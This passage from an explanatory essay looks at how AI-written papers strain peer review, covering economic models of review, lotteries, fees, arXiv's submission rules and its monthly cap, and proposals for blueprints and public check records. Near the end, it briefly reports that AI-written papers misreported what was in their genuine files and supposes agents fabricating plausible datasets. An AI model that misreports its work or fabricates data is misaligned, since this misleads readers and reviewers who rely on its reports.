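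Then AI tools cut the work on each added experiment to half a week. Three experiments now take the weak researcher a week and a half, so he asks for the thorough review too. The editor could require eleven added experiments, which would again take him more than five weeks, but at four hours per experiment, reviewers would spend 44 hours on each paper instead of 12. Alternatively, the editor could make the thorough review less thorough, or the light one more thorough, so that the weak researcher gains less by switching. This moves reviewers' time away from the strong papers, where another hour would establish more. Or the editor could have reviewers examine every paper equally closely.

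Achim proves that, past some level of technology, even the best editorial policy gets no more verified knowledge from the same reviewer hours as papers become easier to produce, and it may get less. Beyond that level, the editor only has to deter weak researchers from imitating strong ones. Any policy that deters them when imitation takes little work would also have deterred them when it took more. The editor could therefore have used the later policy earlier, with the same hours and the same result, so the best result available earlier was at least as good.

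Reviewers then add to the loss by offering fewer hours, because each hour establishes less. If 10% more reviewing would establish 5% more knowledge, and each additional hour is steadily more burdensome, then under Achim's formula this withdrawal makes the total loss about a third larger than the initial one. The decline stops if the editor ends up treating all papers alike. But it continues indefinitely if strong research remains quicker to check in an ambitious format, because the editor then has a reason to keep separating the two groups.

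The result reverses if the editor can observe quality. The editor then gives the thorough review to the strong researcher, and the weak one gains nothing by imitating her. Making papers easier to produce only saves effort, so verified knowledge and reviewer time rise or stay level. Both versions of the model have the same number of researchers, so the harm in Achim's model comes from lost information about quality and would occur even if nobody submitted an extra paper.

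The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. Achim assumes that AI reduces the work of writing papers but not of reviewing them. That assumption fails if AI reviewers become reliable at finding errors, and Achim shows that better checking tools would increase verified knowledge. Reviewers in the model care about the scientific value of their time, although experiments that Achim cites found that money and social incentives also affect reviewing. Authors and reviewers in the model are separate people. Achim thinks that combining the roles would worsen the bottleneck, since a surge in writing would pull people away from reviewing.

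Achim also doesn't fit the model to data, so it can't show where the threshold lies or whether any field has reached the point of decline. The best-supported step of the argument so far is the loss of signal that Achim describes, since polished prose no longer predicts publication among AI-assisted preprints. At *Organization Science*, however, editors could still screen out most of the heavily AI-written manuscripts.

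### When noisy reviews attract more papers

Bergstrom and Gross trace the strain on peer review to submissions. In their model, authors have a rough idea of how good their own papers are, and they submit to an elite journal only if the chance of acceptance justifies the effort and delay. This self-screening filters out some weak papers before the journal has to, but it depends on accurate reviews, because an author with a weak paper stays away when reviewers would probably notice the weakness.

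Bergstrom and Gross illustrate the model with a journal that can publish 20% of a field's papers, where the benefit of publication is five times the burden of submitting, so submitting makes sense for anyone with at least a one-in-five chance of acceptance. Solving their equations with these values gives a submission rate of about 55%. If the random error in reviewers' scores doubles, weaker papers are more likely to get in by luck, so about two-thirds of authors submit, and the journal has to review about 20% more papers to fill the same number of places.

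If the extra papers make reviews less accurate, a feedback loop follows. Editors either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones, scores become noisier, and still more authors submit. Anything else that increases submissions can also start the loop. In the same example, doubling the reward for publication, with no change in reviewers' accuracy, raises the share of authors who submit to about three-quarters. Bergstrom and Gross blame the growing career rewards of prestigious journals, the larger number of journals where authors can try again, and competition for the same reviewers, which leads editors to reject too few papers without review. Language models could strengthen the loop by adding manuscripts or by making rejected ones easier to revise for the next journal.

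Bergstrom and Gross don't expect a complete collapse, in which every author submits every paper to the top journal. They find that noisier reviews can make the average published paper either better or worse. Authors and reviewers lose, but a journal may gain from seeing more papers if its reviewers judge them more accurately than authors do.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that more submissions make reviews less accurate. Disagreement between reviewers showed no clear rise as NeurIPS and ICLR grew, but Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, estimated from ICLR's submission data that review noise increased with size. Conferences can also recruit reviewers from their growing pool of authors, so the loop may be stronger at journals, which mostly rely on volunteers who have no obligation to them.

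### A lottery and a fee

Tang and his co-authors ask whether authors would voluntarily lighten reviewers' load. An author who opts into their lottery accepts, say, a 10% chance that the journal will reject the paper at random before anyone reads it. An author whose paper has a 5% chance of acceptance gives up only half a percentage point, while one with a 60% chance gives up six points. Everyone benefits from the more careful reviews that the remaining papers receive. They show that science benefits most when authors with weak papers enter the lottery and those with strong papers stay out, and that authors acting in their own interest also divide this way.

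Too few authors enter, however, unless they care about the quality of what their field publishes. The voluntary lottery achieves almost none of the possible gain when authors give private success 90% of the weight in their decisions, but more than 80% of it when they give private success 10%. The people who add most to the reviewing load are probably the least likely to join. Paper mills don't care about the quality of the literature, and a researcher who has an agent write a hundred papers a year may not care much either.

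The gains also depend on how steeply review noise falls when reviewers have less to do. Tang and colleagues mostly use a value at which reviewing 10% fewer papers would cut the noise by 57%. With that value, a well-designed lottery more than makes up for a doubling of review noise, which would otherwise lower the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. A 57% drop is a lot to expect from so little relief, and the evidence from conferences is mixed, though they regard a sufficiently strong effect as a modest assumption. They present the lottery as a thought experiment, and it is more useful for measuring how much authors would have to care than as a policy for journals.

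Fees don't rely on public spirit. In the two-researcher example, suppose the journal charges a fee for the thorough review that is worth four weeks of the weak researcher's work. The three experiments and the fee now add up to five and a half weeks of his work, so he goes back to submitting the single trial. The strong researcher, who values the thorough review at eight weeks of work, still pays. Reviewers have nothing extra to read, and the fee keeps working however easy papers become to produce.

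A flat fee on every submission would not separate them, because the weak researcher would pay it whichever review he chose. Journals that charge for submission typically charge a flat fee. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% had a submission fee, with a median of $143. Flat fees could still slow the loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe. Only the ratio of reward to cost matters in their model, so doubling the cost of submitting would cancel the effect of doubling the reward.

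Fees have drawbacks. The same fee is a greater burden for researchers with fewer resources, and a paper mill can pass it on to its customers. A fee that rises with scope is highest for the work that journals most want. Achim describes another model, by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, in which the right fees prevent the losses from an AI-driven surge in submissions, but a journal would have to know what those fees are.

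Authors could also pay directly for the reviewer time they use. Achim finds that private information would then stop distorting reviewers' attention, because each researcher would pay the full cost of the review she asked for. But paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward careful or thorough reviewing, so journals would need a way to judge the reviews as well.

### arXiv's four rules

arXiv has tried none of these mechanisms. Its volunteer moderators check only whether each paper belongs on the server, but they were running out of time. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to Boboris, or about one for every four or five papers. arXiv introduced four rules in a year.

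| Date | Rule | A likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Survey articles in computer science must already have passed peer review | Present the survey as new research |
| January 2026 | An institutional email address no longer qualifies a newcomer to submit, so most need an established author to endorse them | Find a willing endorser |
| May 2026 | Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper face a one-year ban | Run a reference checker first |
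| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month | Have co-authors take turns submitting |

The rule on surveys responded to a large number of papers that summarise other papers. The stated reason was that AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write (Ma, 2026, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*). The rule saves moderators' time by relying on journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also scarce.

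The endorsement rule requires an established researcher willing to vouch for the author, which a language model can't supply. In Achim's terms, this is a signal that doesn't become easier to produce as AI improves. But the rule favours newcomers who already know established researchers, which conflicts with Merton's universalism.

The one-year ban punishes carelessness. According to CERN Courier (2026), it can be triggered by citations of papers that don't exist or leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told the magazine that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence" of hallucinated AI output. This high standard protects honest authors from false accusations, but a fabricated paper would pass if its author removed these signs.

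Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. Some offences need more checking than others. One study found invented references in 1 in 277 papers elsewhere in early 2026. If arXiv's rate were the same, about 150 of October's submissions would have had one. Software could look up the references in every paper, and moderators could then confirm the suspicious ones. No such test exists for a careless argument or a misplaced number, so enforcement will probably concentrate on references, and authors will learn to check those.

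arXiv's broadest rule limited every submitter, in every subject, to two papers a month. Submitters may also have no more than three papers in progress at once, and papers that moderators reject still count toward the monthly cap. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that arXiv's complaints included thin papers with a narrow scope and "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several.

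Other venues have also set limits. For its 2026 conference, ICLR rejected papers with invented references, and some journals have restricted papers that only mine public health datasets. STOC capped submissions per author, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announced a quota. TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19, according to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

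Limits on dataset papers are well targeted because formulaic and duplicate studies are concentrated in a few public datasets. But a blunt limit would also stop useful replications, since many of the replications in SCORE used existing data. If editors instead asked for a question that nobody had answered with the same data, and for confirmation in a second dataset, they would stop most duplicates and let most replications through.

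### The first month of the cap

Submissions set another record in October despite the cap. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so authors could not have inflated September's total by rushing papers in beforehand. Submissions rose about 4% from September to October, compared with the roughly 3% a month implied by doubling every two years. Monthly totals vary by more than that difference, so the figures give no sign of a slowdown but can't rule out a small one.

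As at STOC, a limit on each person does not cap the total. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would have reached October's total. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not its other authors, so a group of five could post 120 papers a year without breaking the rule. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, predicted on the second day that large collaborations would have different members submit. Times Higher Education reports that "prolific" authors say there are explanations for their output.

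The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the cap served its purpose of reducing the moderators' workload. If a few people had been taking up most of the moderators' time, limiting them could reduce that workload even while submissions from everyone else grew. Support tickets and rejections would be better measures.

### Who the cap constrains

Avasthi (2026), a biologist and advocate of preprints, argues that the cap makes the pace at which science enters the record depend on how much arXiv's volunteers can read. Before AI, the time needed to write a paper limited how many people could submit. Researchers who use agents to run analyses overnight can move from one result to the next in days. They would reach the cap first, she writes, and they are often the people science most needs working in the open.

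Most researchers have never submitted anywhere near 24 papers in a year, so the cap doesn't yet slow science much. Her objection is stronger for bursts of work and for the future. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters together. If agents make it normal for one person to produce a sound result every week, a limit of two a month will leave about half of them unposted.

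Avasthi also thinks the cap is poorly targeted. She cites Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who attributes much of the strain to a relatively small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers. The cap applies equally to all categories, although the main AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while the others doubled. A paper mill can also rotate submitters to avoid the cap as easily as a collaboration can. A rule aimed at authors with many rejected papers would fit Dietterich's description better, although a mill could avoid that too by opening new accounts.

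Her most important objection is that authors will probably hold back null results, which a field needs to keep false claims from being accepted as fact. arXiv hopes that a limit will lead people to send only their strongest work, and authors can partly tell which papers those are, but an author who has three finished papers and can submit only two will probably leave out the null result. A cap that exempted short reports of null results would avoid this, as long as the exemption didn't become another route for mass-produced papers.

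Avasthi wants arXiv to use AI to handle the volume of papers that AI creates. Authors would attach their raw data, code, instrument outputs and version histories, and papers with good records would go through quickly while the others waited for a closer look. Honest researchers produce these records anyway, and she argues that faking them convincingly at scale would be much harder. Audits of AI-written papers partly support her, because problems were easier to spot with the code and logs. However, many of those papers misreported what was in their genuine files. An agent could also generate a plausible dataset along with the code that analyses it, though this is harder for a trial with volunteers and a sleep laboratory than for a simulation.

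Jessica distinguishes two kinds of automatic check. Integrity filters look for plagiarism, fake citations, or missing code and data. Epistemic filters are meant to assess the quality of research from signs such as preregistration, statistical significance or robustness to other analyses. She thinks integrity filters are less controversial. Once a journal rewards the signs used by epistemic filters, authors start working on those signs instead of the research. Her view fits Achim's model, in which preliminary information helps the editor only if authors can't manipulate it. She would not ban AI from review, but would have each tool's developers state how they assume a sign relates to a paper's quality, so that researchers can dispute the assumption.

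### Records of who checked what

The caps, fees and lotteries all ration a fixed amount of checking. Another approach is to make each check more productive. Ma argues that papers waste reviewers' time by presenting arguments as prose, because each reader has to find the central claims, match them to their evidence, and identify unstated assumptions. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram that shows claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate items, joined by links such as "supports" and "contradicts". The idea comes from mathematics, where people divide a long proof into small steps that different volunteers can formalise.

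For the trial of evening walks, a blueprint might link the claim of 22 extra minutes to the sleep measurements, and link those to the assumption that the sensors worked equally well in both groups. A sensor specialist could check that assumption without reading the rest. If the blueprint takes the researcher ten hours to prepare and saves each careful reader two, it saves time overall once more than five people check the paper. Most papers have only two or three reviewers and few careful readers afterwards, so blueprints would be more useful for influential claims than for routine ones. Ma has built a prototype, but it focuses on whether claims are valid and leaves their novelty and importance to other remedies, so it would do little about large numbers of true but trivial results.

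Zong and Zhang propose a public record of the checks people make on papers. Each entry would state which claim and which exact version of the paper someone checked, how deeply they checked it, what evidence and conflicts of interest they had, and how much they used AI. The administrators would verify each contributor's identity privately, and contributors could sign publicly or use a stable pseudonym. Contributors would give their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, because experiments in other settings have found that people's assessments shift towards those they can see.

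Some corrections that took years might have come sooner with such a record. Greenberg had to read 242 papers to learn that only ten contained data on β-amyloid in muscle. Readers of the MIT preprint could have seen from the record that no outsider had confirmed where the data came from, although they could not have learned from it that the data were false.

Zong and Zhang also want the record to direct people to the checks that would add most. Their illustrative score multiplies six quantities, including how uncertain a claim is, how much depends on it, how neglected it has been and how much the check would add, then divides the product by the effort required. For example, two audits might need the same skills and three hours each. The first would be the only audit of an obscure trial, with scores of 0.6 for uncertainty, 0.3 for importance, 0.9 for neglect and 0.5 for what the check would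 add. The second would be the sixth audit of a famous trial, with scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.081 and 0.0018, so the first audit scores 45 times as high. Because the quantities are multiplied, an unchecked result that matters to nobody scores close to zero, which is the right outcome when there are many trivial true papers.

However, someone has to supply the numbers, and reviewers at NeurIPS agreed less about a paper's likely impact than about its quality. A record like this could also fill up with plausible but worthless entries, and Zong and Zhang accept that even an "unverified" label might lend a poor paper some legitimacy. They would list almost anything but reserve experts' attention for a selected part of the record.

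Zong and Zhang would also make each check citable, so that people get credit for it, because writing up a check takes extra time. They suggest requiring little structure for a short note and more for a deep audit. No pilot has tested the design, so nobody knows whether researchers who turn down or ignore 78% of review invitations would spend time recording the checks they already do.
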